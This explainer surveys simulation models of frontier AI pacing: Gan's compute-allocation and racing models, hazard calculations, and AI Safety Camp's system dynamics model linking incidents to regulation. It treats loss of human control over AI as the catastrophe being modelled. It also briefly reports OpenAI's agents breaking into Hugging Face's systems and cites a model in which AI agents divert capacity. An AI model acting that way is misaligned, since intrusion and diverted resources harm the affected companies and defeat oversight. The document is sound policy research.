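# Simulation models of AI release, compute and safety-investment decisions

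## What these models contain and what they are for

Simulation models of frontier AI policy (policy for the most capable AI systems at a given time) are sets of equations or programmed rules used to calculate what would follow from a decision under certain assumptions. Researchers use them to compare choices that no lab or government can test first and reverse later. They borrowed most of the methods from economists, who had long modelled patent races, and environmental economists, who had modelled catastrophes that become more likely as a stock such as pollution builds up. Several models from 2026 are responses to proposals for "pacing the frontier", a phrase that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction.

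### Three decisions that depend on one another

A frontier lab or its regulator has to decide when to finish or release a system, how to divide computing capacity, and how much to spend on safety and when. A lab can finish an AI system and use it internally long before anyone outside has access, but simulation models often treat finishing and release as one event. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a single regulated lab. The value of customer services in that model rises with the capability the frontier has reached that month, so customers in effect receive each improvement as soon as the lab has it.

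The decisions depend on one another because they draw on the same compute (chips, data centres and electricity). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute between customers, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for safety research leaves a smaller share for the other two. Taking compute from capability research also delays the lab's finishing date. In the paper's scenario, halving the capability research share from 50 to 25 percent delays completion only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because the lab's total compute keeps growing and a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

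The finishing date, in turn, affects how much a given safety budget achieves. Delay gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but it also lengthens the period in which the lab operates its existing models. Within the budget, knowledge gained early protects every later model, but later research may be more productive because stronger models help with it. Finishing also frees the compute that capability research was using. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the best source of compute for extra safety work depends on whether this freed compute can serve customers at once. If it can, each month of delay harms customers a lot, and the extra safety compute should come from their share. If it can't, delay harms them little, and capability research should give up some compute too.

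### The parts that most models share

These models usually represent capability as a single number. Gan's index runs from 0, an AI that fully automates coding, to 1, an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He calls the period between them takeoff. Values between 0 and 1 have no meaning outside the model. At full speed, meaning with a lab's usual compute shares and no regulation, the index passes one half after about 15 of the 18 months, but this timing is a result of the growth equation Gan chose.

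Compute is the main input, and in Gan's models it doubles every six months whatever the lab or the regulator does. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge. Nobody has measured this stock, so Gan defines its unit by its effect. Adding about 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger of a model at a given capability and pace. In his scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

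Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month, if none has happened before. It rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge. The definition of catastrophe differs between models; Gan defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Models of labs cover adoption, meaning how widely people use a system, in much less detail, often only as the share of compute that serves customers. Adoption is central to Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), in which a regulator controls how fast a technology of unknown danger scales up. Slow scaling gives society time to learn about harms and mitigate them, though in the model mitigation can get harder as the technology spreads.

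The last common part is a decision rule, which sets what the lab or regulator does at each date. Two examples are "give capability research 10 percent of compute" and "slow down whenever the hazard would exceed 1 percent a month". Under the first rule, how well safety research goes affects the danger but not the dates when capability arrives. The second rule caps the danger, so the results of safety research change the dates instead.

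### From monthly hazard to a probability

Hazards add up over time, and probabilities do not. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 12 times 0.01, or 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year comes out slightly lower, because each month's danger counts only if the world got through the months before. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each short interval gives a survival probability of exp(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

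P = 1 − exp(−H).

For H = 0.12, this gives about 11 percent. For H = ln 4, about 1.39, the survival probability is one quarter, so P is 75 percent. The 75 percent figure recurs throughout this literature because the AI Futures Project, in a worked example, judged it to be the probability of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff period, and Gan used that judgment as an input.

Unlike a probability, a cumulative hazard can exceed 1, and so can a monthly hazard, which is strictly a rate. At the end of Gan's full-speed path the hazard reaches 1.20 a month, and a full month at that rate would carry a probability of about 70 percent. Probability also rises more slowly as the cumulative hazard grows, which matters when comparing policies. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 roughly halves the probability, from 11 percent to 6, but halving one of 1.39 lowers the probability only from 75 percent to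 50. A policy that cuts the hazard by the same fraction can therefore look strong or weak depending on the starting hazard the modeller chose.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard accrues for each month spent at a capability level, because each month of use is another chance for the model to cause harm. Step hazard accrues for each unit of capability gained, however fast the lab gains it, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

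Gan uses a mountain climb as an illustration. Each day spent high up is dangerous because of the weather, and each stretch of rock is dangerous to climb. With invented numbers, suppose the hazard is 0.01 for each day on the mountain and 0.10 for the rock as a whole. A ten-day climb then has a cumulative hazard of 0.20, which is an 18 percent chance of disaster. Taking twenty days over the same route doubles the weather hazard but leaves the rock hazard unchanged, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.30 and the chance of disaster to 26 percent. But if the climbers learn enough from going slowly to halve both hazards, the total falls to 0.15 and the chance of disaster to 14 percent.

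The algebra for AI has the same shape. Write F for capability, h(F) for state hazard per month and k(F) for step hazard per unit of capability. Leaving safety knowledge aside, the monthly hazard is h(F) plus k(F) times the speed at which F is rising. Adding this up over capability levels instead of months gives

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where t′(F) is the number of months the lab spends per unit of capability. Speed has cancelled out of the second term. Slowing down raises the first term and leaves the second alone, so if safety research produces nothing, a lab that holds its research share below the usual level ends up with more cumulative hazard than one at full speed. The case for slowing down therefore rests on safety knowledge, which scales down both kinds of hazard and has longer to accumulate before each level on a slower path. A complete pause works a little differently: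 step hazard stops while it lasts, and state hazard continues at the level where capability has frozen.

This cancellation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid jumps were disproportionately dangerous, slowing down would directly reduce step hazard, and a lab rushing to catch up after a pause could increase it.

Modellers also disagree about which dangers are state risks and which are step risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the creation of superintelligent AI as one large step risk, and asteroids, supervolcanoes and war as state risks. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. All natural risks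 together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. Delay is clearly better when compared with natural risks alone, and the choice becomes difficult only once he counts other human-made dangers, such as engineered pathogens. In Gan's models, by contrast, AI is both a state risk and a step risk, so the danger of waiting comes from the same technology the lab is delaying.

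### Four kinds of model

System dynamics models consist of stocks (quantities that accumulate), flows (rates that change them) and feedback loops. Capability might be a stock whose inflow grows with capability, because better systems speed up research. In another loop, visible harm might create public pressure for regulation, which then slows the inflow. The modeller sets the loops and their strengths, then simulates how the stocks change over time. The model doesn't have to assume that anyone chooses the best option. A legal minimum for safety spending can arise within the simulation as a delayed political reaction to an accident.

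In a one-planner optimisation, a single decision-maker picks the best policy for a stated goal within stated limits. In Gan's paper on allocating compute, a regulator chooses how to divide compute over time to minimise cumulative hazard, while capping both the services customers lose and the delay to any capability milestone. The technology and the growth of compute are fixed, and the lab is assumed to obey. Competition is also fixed, because a 12-month deadline represents a rival who might overtake, and the rival does not react to anything. A minimum safety share in this setting is a choice the planner makes and the lab carries out.

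In equilibrium models of competition, each lab chooses what suits it best given what the others do, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no lab would gain by changing only its own. In Gan's racing model, every lab picks one constant research share. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. The number of labs, the prize and the safety effort are fixed. Unlike a one-planner model, this kind of model can show that a safety rule leaves the race as fast as before, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

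Agent-based models simulate many separate actors who follow decision rules and whose interactions produce the overall outcome. The actors might be labs, investors, users or regulators, and the rules can be as crude as copying whichever neighbour did best in the last round. The modeller specifies the rules and who interacts with whom, then observes what pattern forms, usually over many runs because the results depend partly on chance. In such a model, compliance with a requirement to devote a minimum share of resources to safety could spread or collapse depending on how many labs complied at the start.

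The boundaries are loose. Gan's lab models also have stocks and flows, for instance, with a planner or a set of competitors on top.

### Forecasts, comparisons and assumptions

A conditional comparison, which identifies which of several policies does better if the assumptions hold, is often more useful to a decision-maker than a forecast of what will happen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how projections shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

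Nearly all the models of AI pacing yield comparisons of this kind, which are easy to misread. In Gan's racing model, three competing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The 18 months was an input. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's example, then adjusted the strength of the competition until racing labs chose the research share that corresponds to it. The model did produce the 69 months, but that result depends on those inputs. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk.

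A comparison between policies can still hold when an input is wrong. In Gan's allocation model, full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and one way of funding safety research out of customers' compute lowers it to 51 percent. If full speed carries a 25 percent probability instead, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the policy comes within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. Other comparisons depend more on the input. Removing the commercial contest from Gan's racing model eliminates more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the 75 percent case, but only 69 percent in the 25 percent case.

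Swapping 75 for 25 changes a parameter, a number that goes into a model. A structural assumption is a choice about which quantities the model includes and how they affect one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk, changes a structural assumption. In earlier work, extinction risk grows with a power of consumption, so each doubling of consumption multiplies the risk by the same factor. The study also tries a more cautious formula in which risk rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds a fixed amount. After a few doublings, the two formulas give very different risks.

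Calibration sets a model's parameters so that it reproduces stated targets, without changing the model's structure. The targets can be data, but in Gan's scenario they are judgments. Besides matching the 18 months and the 75 percent, he fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's view that a particular regime of outside risk assessment would lower the probability to about 40 percent. To do this, he has to represent the regime as a 12-month pause with constant compute, which is a further modelling choice.

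A model's structure can determine whether slowing down helps. Gan shows that slower development always adds hazard, however productive the safety research, if state hazard is the same at every capability level, there is no step hazard, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate over calendar time, and the danger ends with the takeoff period. Under these assumptions, a slow lab has the same safety knowledge as a fast lab at each date but is exposed to the hazard for more months.

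## System dynamics models of capability, harm and regulation

Gan's models start from a slowdown already imposed and calculate its effect on the danger. System dynamics modellers have also studied an earlier stage, in which rising AI capability might itself cause the harm, public anger and regulation that lead to a slowdown. The most relevant example comes from AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams work on AI safety projects. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described their model in June 2026 in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*. According to *AI Safety Camp 11*, a list of the programme's projects, the project aims to map pathways to an international treaty that pauses AI development, without assuming that a treaty is the best option.

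System dynamics models contain reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction, and balancing loops, in which a change sets off a response that pushes back towards equilibrium. *SDGym* (2023), which introduces software for training AI agents inside such models, also distinguishes the qualitative diagram of causes from the simulation of stocks and flows, which needs numbers that may be wrong even when the diagram is right.

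### The AI Safety Camp model

The team began by describing in plain English the feedback loops it thought important. One group looked for research that supported or challenged these descriptions while another drew them as connected maps. The team then turned the maps into a simulation in Insight Maker, a web-based modelling tool. It included a variable only if it helped complete a research-backed feedback loop related to limiting AI capability. When the simulation gave an implausible outcome, the team revisited the logic behind it.

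The model has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technology and the market forces that drive AI development. These produce the present and future harms in the second layer, Perception. The third layer is Response, where activism, public concern and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation, which in turn restricts growth in the bottom layer.

Four core feedback loops run through these layers. In the first, better AI improves research tools and attracts investment, which further increase capability, so capability grows exponentially. In the second, stronger AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but it also makes the systems they have to control more powerful. The third loop can restrain the first. Advancing capability increases loss of control, which adds to future risk, and it also harms society today. Together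 these drive public grievance, which leads to regulation. In the fourth, activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation and vested interests obstruct it, which determines how well the third loop works.

Vested interests can also strengthen the first loop. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the industry has more money to lobby against a pause, so development continues and dependence deepens. Companies can reduce political pressure without making AI less dangerous, by making voluntary commitments with low, self-reported standards or narrowing "safety" to low-stakes problems. The team thinks a visible incident or scandal could disrupt these dynamics.

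*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar link from public concern to limits on capability, but much of the regulation it describes consists of pass-or-fail requirements, such as licences and mandatory evaluations, that a developer must meet before scaling up further. The AI Safety Camp model instead treats regulation as a continuous drag.

Every variable in the model runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and the team warns that many of the model's assumptions break down there. The common scale simplifies the arithmetic, but it also makes different quantities look comparable. For example, present harm and future risk both increase public grievance, but nobody has shown that a present harm of 0.4 angers people as much as a future risk of 0.4.

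The scale also makes every quantity continuous. Public anger often follows major, unpredictable events, which the team replaces with an "incident rate" that it compares to an expected value. Suppose one country has an incident of size 0.05 every month and another has a single incident of size 0.6 each year. Their incident rates are the same, but if legislators act only after an incident larger than 0.5, the second country gets a law within a year and the first never does. The second case may be more realistic, since *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a single high-profile failure may trigger a cascade of regulation.

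*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models public trust in AI-driven governance. Trust and controversies affect each other, and a controversy can arrive as a sudden shock. The main result is that the system recovers from a shock if ρ(J) < 1, where J is a matrix that carries a small disturbance forward by one step. Its spectral radius, ρ(J), measures whether disturbances shrink or grow over time. Only a change in the parameters, not a shock, can move the system across the boundary at ρ(J) = 1. The model therefore leaves out regulatory cascades, in which an incident permanently changes how a government regulates.

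### The capacity-limiter model

The AI Safety Camp team also built a much smaller model to find out when regulation can stop a self-reinforcing process. Its two main quantities are capacity and a limiter. The outcome depends on the rate at which the gap between them converts into more limiter, relative to the rate at which capacity accelerates. If the conversion rate is higher, capacity eventually levels off. If the rates are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if the conversion rate is lower, it grows exponentially.

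The post describes this behaviour without giving equations. A reconstruction that reproduces it is

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L),

where C is capacity, L is the limiter, a is the acceleration rate and k is the conversion rate. Both stocks grow in proportion to the gap C − L, the part of capacity that regulation doesn't yet hold back. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at the rate (a − k)(C − L), so it shrinks when k is larger than a and grows when k is smaller. Starting from C = 1 and L = 0, with a = 0.5, capacity develops as follows.

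| Time | No regulation (k = 0) | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 148 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 296 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

With k = 0.75, capacity levels off at 3 because the limiter catches up with it. When the limiter starts at zero, the ceiling is the starting capacity times k/(k − a), which rises steeply as k falls toward a. At k = 0.55, capacity levels off at 11.

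Slow regulation corresponds to k = 0.25. The limiter keeps growing and reaches about 147 by time 20, so a regulator looking only at its own record would see rules tightening faster and faster. By then capacity has reached 296, and the gap doubles every 2.8 time units. In this model, regulation that responds too slowly halves the long-run growth rate but never stops growth.

Starting regulation late raises the level at which capacity settles. If k is 0.75 but regulation begins only at time 2, when capacity has already grown to 2.7, capacity still levels off, but at 8.2 instead of 3. How much this matters depends on whether anything irreversible happens between those two levels.

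A lasting delay can do more damage than a late start. If regulators always respond to the gap as it was some time ago, having k larger than a is no longer enough to make capacity settle. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.75, capacity fails to settle at any level once the delay exceeds about 1.5 time units, slightly longer than the 1.4 units in which unregulated capacity doubles. This delay is an addition to the reconstruction and an exception to the team's claim that everything except the ratio affects only the scale of the graph. The reconstruction also assumes that a stays constant. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a rises, and a previously sufficient conversion rate becomes too low.

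### Delay and loss between an incident and a rule

In the full model, a long chain of events replaces k. The main finding of WillPetillo and colleagues is that the path from AI advances to governance has many steps, with delay and loss at each. People have to become aware of an incident, awareness has to turn into grievance, grievance into political pressure, and pressure into a political response. To use invented numbers, if each of these four steps passes on 80 percent of what it receives, only 41 percent reaches the end. A conversion rate of 0.75 would then fall to 0.31, and a capacity that would have levelled off would instead grow exponentially.

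The EU's AI Act shows how loss can occur at an early step. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators didn't adapt the definition of "serious" when they added the sections on AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI finds that only one of the Act's criteria, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly apply to the break-in. An incident that drew wide attention might therefore never be reported through the official channel.

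The AI Safety Camp team concludes that anything that skips or shortens a step is valuable. Even weak-looking transparency laws, such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States, could be important if they help the government respond faster to future incidents. The team considers gain, meaning amplification that makes up for losses elsewhere, even more important. Gain could come from the public overreacting to an incident or reacting strongly to what it implies about the future, or from politicians going further than voters demand. In the example above, extra amplification by a factor of 1.7 anywhere in the chain would raise the conversion rate from 0.31 to 0.52, just over the threshold. But gain also amplifies false alarms, and an overreaction to a harmless incident would restrict AI as much as a justified response to a dangerous one.

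Waiting for incidents may be the wrong approach. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* argues that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and what effects they have, it may be too late to intervene effectively. It recommends that policymakers have the capacity to act early and to scale up their response. In the reconstruction, acting early means giving the limiter a head start of L = 0.5. This lowers the ceiling from 3 to 2 when k is 0.75, but only delays the gap's growth by 2.8 time units when k is 0.25. Early action therefore can't replace a fast response later.

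### Loops that would change the result

Exponential capability growth is a structural assumption, and other feedback loops would produce a different path. In *Toward a new AI winter* (2026), investment in AI goes through booms and busts. A growing market lets demand recover quickly after a slump, which sets off another race to invest, and supply overshoots again. Each boom and bust is bigger than the last. If AI development followed this pattern, a regulator could mistake a slump in investment for the effect of its own rules. However, according to the paper, economic forces alone didn't cause past AI winters (periods when interest and funding collapsed). The modeled cycles are also in investment and demand, and existing AI systems would keep their capabilities even if funding fell.

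Harm can also slow AI without regulation. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), households own a stock of AI capacity and replace it each period from the economy's output. After a loss, they have less to invest, and the next period's capacity falls by 20 percent. AI services become scarcer, which gives the modelled AI agents a stronger incentive to use capacity productively instead of diverting it, and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. Without further losses, saving rebuilds the stock and the risk rises again. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that AI capacity wears out completely every period, because a longer-lasting stock would shrink less after one bad period.

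### Peer-reviewed models and World3

No peer-reviewed system dynamics model of frontier AI regulation appears to exist. The closest peer-reviewed models deal with AI inside organisations. *An Enterprise View for Artificial Intelligence Capability and Governance* (2024) uses data from municipal governments in Mexico to simulate the trade-offs in building shared data and information systems for AI. Its simulations suggest that emphasising information technology governance may create a strong foundation for AI capability. Governance here means how a government manages its own data and systems, so the result doesn't contradict a model in which regulation restrains AI companies. *The Impact of AI Integration on Project Lifecycle Dynamics* (2026) applies system dynamics to project management.

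*System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, a conference paper by Moosavihaghighi, deals more directly with public policy. It draws on American data from 2000 to 2024 on AI investment, productivity, employment, inequality and training. In one reinforcing loop, AI investment raises productivity and therefore wealth, which pays for more AI investment. In a balancing loop, government policy improves skills and employment, which reduces inequality. Moosavihaghighi also expects public dissatisfaction to prompt regulation, much as in the AI Safety Camp model.

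Moosavihaghighi's simulation suggests that without intervention, the expansion of DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese AI model, may raise American unemployment to 6.5 percent and the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) to 0.52 by 2035. With a progressive AI tax, retraining and employment quotas, the figures are 4.8 percent and 0.42. A Gini coefficient of 0.42 would reverse three quarters of the rise from 0.411 to 0.447 that the paper reports between 2000 and 2024. Data from those 24 years can constrain the model's account of the past, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of a competitor that became prominent only at the end of the period, or of an AI tax that the United States has never had.

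The best-known precedent for all these models is World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it to simulate population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources up to 2100. In the standard run, growth continues until resources run short, and industrial output and population then collapse during the 21st century. Graham Turner compared the scenarios with 30 years of data in 2008 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in 2021 and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress and shows declines without a collapse. The scenarios diverge strongly only after 2020, so nearly five decades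 of data could not distinguish between these two, which have very different implications for policy.

### The objection about false precision

A common objection to system dynamics is that it represents poorly understood concepts as precise numbers and so makes them look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues call this the reification trap. Someone who sees a graph on which public grievance reaches 0.62 may assume that grievance is a well-defined quantity that somebody has measured.

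The team replies that a modeller can state an assumption exactly and still doubt it. Its list of known unknowns grew as the model developed, because having to calculate with unexamined assumptions made the team uncomfortable with them. A bare probability can hide more than a feedback model does. Jonas, Echo and colleagues complain in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* that a claim such as "1.6% risk of AGI catastrophe" leaves unclear which conditions would have to combine to cause the catastrophe. A feedback model at least sets out such conditions, so others can dispute them.

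This reply is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about those who see only its graphs and never had to confront the assumptions. It also offers little help to a government choosing between, say, protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports. That choice depends on how strong each link in the chain is, and stating an estimate of that strength doesn't make it accurate. The team also reconsidered the model's logic whenever an outcome seemed implausible, so a plausible outcome partly reflects what the team already expected and isn't independent evidence for it.

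The team did no sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold), citing limited time and tools. Insight Maker's *Systems KeLE* collection includes a demonstration of the tool's sensitivity analysis function, though the function may not work on a model that keeps some of its logic in macro code. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* lists incident response speed and transparency among the governance variables with the most leverage in the model. The lack of sensitivity analysis particularly weakens this claim, because the team would have to vary the inputs to rank them by their effect.

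The team values the diagram more than the simulation. It uses the outputs mainly as a consistency check and sees the model more as an educational resource than as a research product. Used that way, the model can help a policymaker find the steps at which a response to an incident might stall, though not decide which to fix first. The capacity-limiter model provides a more precise test of whether regulation responds faster than capability accelerates. Applying it would require measuring both rates in comparable units, which nobody appears to have done.

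## Models of how one lab should divide its compute

In Gan's allocation model, a regulator that wants a lab to do more safety research must take compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then advances more slowly. The regulator looks for the least risky split that keeps lost service within a cap and delay within 12 months. Gan uses the same kind of lab in two companion papers, one on risk ceilings and one on racing labs.

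### The five equations

The lab's total compute, K, starts at 1 and doubles every six months:

K = 2^(t/6),

where t is the time in months. The lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, and the three shares add up to 1. Because the total is growing, a constant share is a growing amount. A lab that never changes its shares has eight times as much compute in each use by month 18.

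Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and the square root represents diminishing returns, so the lab needs four times the compute to double its pace. The term φ(F) is research productivity when the lab's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period to represent AI speeding up AI research.

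Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)).

At the usual safety share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1 and the lab gains σ = 0.086 units of knowledge a month. Half of this gain needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, as capability research does.

Neither K nor F appears in the knowledge equation, so the lab's safety researchers learn no faster at month 18 than in month 0, even though they have eight times the compute and a far stronger model to help them. The same model makes capability research ten times as productive. This asymmetry makes the scenario more dangerous. In a variant where growth in total compute also speeds up the half of safety research that uses compute, the probability of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent.

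The monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The bracket contains the state hazard and the step hazard, both of which fall as safety knowledge grows. Gan assumes that each contributes half of the total hazard at full speed, and that three quarters of that total comes from the upper half of the capability range. A lab at full speed crosses that upper half in the last three months.

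The last equation gives the value of customer services at each moment:

value = e^(−rt) × √(10^F × i × K).

Customers benefit from more compute (iK) and from better models (10^F, which rises tenfold by the end). The first factor discounts later services by 3 percent a year. Because of the square root, taking away about 22 percent of customers' compute reduces the value they get by only 11.5 percent. Compute beyond what customers can use adds nothing. The result is an index of usefulness that doesn't include prices or revenue, so the model can't show who would bear the financial cost of a policy.

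### Two worked examples

If the lab halves its capability research share x from 50 to 25 percent, it still needs the same total research effort to reach F = 1. The effort accumulated by month t is proportional to √x × (2^(t/12) − 1). The exponent is t/12 because K doubles every six months, so √K doubles every twelve. At the 50 percent share, the lab reaches F = 1 in 18 months, when the second factor is 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83. Halving x divides √x by 1.41, so the second factor has to reach 1.83 × 1.41 = 2.59. Solving 2^(t/12) = 3.59 gives t = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

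Halving a lab's research compute would delay its research by 4.1 months, given diminishing returns and growth in compute. Without either effect, the research would take twice as long, a delay of 18 months. Diminishing returns alone would cut the delay to 7.5 months, because the lost half of the compute was the less productive half. Growth in compute alone would cut it to 5.4 months.

The same calculation applies to the minimum shares of compute that the AI Futures Project suggests for a slowdown, which are 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. These leave 5 percent for capability research. A lab that kept to them throughout would finish in month 33, which exceeds a 12-month limit on delay. But the AI Futures Project also assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. With this leakage,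 the lab would finish in month 28, about ten months late and within the limit.

Suppose the lab raises its safety share from 5 to 14.77 percent by taking compute from customers. The share is then 2.95 times as large, but the rate of learning rises to only ½ + ½ × √2.95, or 1.36, times its usual level. To double the rate, the lab would need a safety share of 45 percent, which would leave customers with only 5 percent.

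Over 18 months the lab accumulates 2.11 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, a gain of 36 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. This modest gain in learning reduces risk so much only because each unit of knowledge is easy to acquire in the model, which depends on the value Gan chose for σ.

### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
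| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% (lower case 25%) | 75% is a judgment of the AI Futures Project; Gan added the lower case |
| Probability under a safety regime | 40% (lower case 10%) | 40% is a judgment of the AI Futures Project; the lower case follows from scaling |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | Based on the AI Futures Project's judgment of a rival's catch-up time |
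| Shares for research, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumption |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption, matching one lab's spending |
| Returns to research compute | Square root | Assumption |
| Research productivity and service quality at the end | 10 times the start | Assumption |
| State hazard's part of the total | Half | Assumption |
| Danger in the upper half of capability | Three quarters | Assumption |
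| Safety learning that needs no compute | Half | Assumption |
| Scale of research productivity | – | Fitted to the 18 months |
| Level of the hazard functions | – | Fitted to the 75% |
| Safety productivity, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Services customers may lose | 11.5% of the takeoff period's total | Policy setting |

The first three judgments come from one worked example in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Its writers say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and they give the numbers "for the sake of example". The 40 percent is for a regime in which labs must keep their assessed risk below a limit while the United States stays ahead of China. The proposal gives no calculation for the 40 percent or the 75 percent. The 12-month limit also comes from the proposal, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up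 if American labs stopped.

Gan converts the 40 percent figure into a value for σ by treating the whole regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share. Twelve months at 0.086 units a month add 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the later hazard by 64 percent, from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02 of state hazard, bringing the total to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

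Besides giving labs more time, the regime that the AI Futures Project had in mind encourages them to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their models closely and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. The calibration credits all of the improvement to a year of ordinary safety research, so it probably makes that research look more productive than the original judgment implied. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, σ would be 0.060, and the best policy funded by customers would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 51 percent.

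The growth of compute is better supported, at least for one company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by 300 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which means they quadrupled, or doubled every six months. Gan calls this a fast case because Anthropic was growing faster than most labs and because spending is not the same as installed chips.

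### Customers or capability research

In the main comparisons, the lab can withhold customer services worth about two months of normal service. If it uses this allowance for a constant increase in safety research, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and safety research's share rises to 14.77 percent. Gan then calculates what one more percentage point for safety research would achieve, and how much service customers would lose, depending on which use of compute it was taken from.

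Taking the point from capability research delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which removes more than five times as much hazard as the longer exposure adds. As a result, a point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers.

Customers lose something even if the point comes out of capability research, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases when it finishes. In the model, a lab needs no more capability research once F reaches 1, so it could then raise customers' share of compute from 45 to 95 percent. How much this delay hurts customers depends on whether they could use the extra compute.

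| Source of one more point for safety | Hazard removed | Service lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

When the customers' share of compute jumps from 35.2 percent to c at the moment of completion, the value of their services is multiplied by √(c/0.352). In the table's two capability research cases, the value rises by 64 percent with c at 95 percent and by 13 percent with c at 45 percent. The two sources of compute cost the same when the value rises by 34 percent, at c = 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that share after completion, the compute for extra safety research should come from them. If they could use only a smaller share, the lab should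 also slow down.

Anthropic's share prospectus gives some support to the view that customers could use the freed compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company pools its compute across all workloads, and customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. But Gan points out that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that leased infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. Chips bought for training might be an example.

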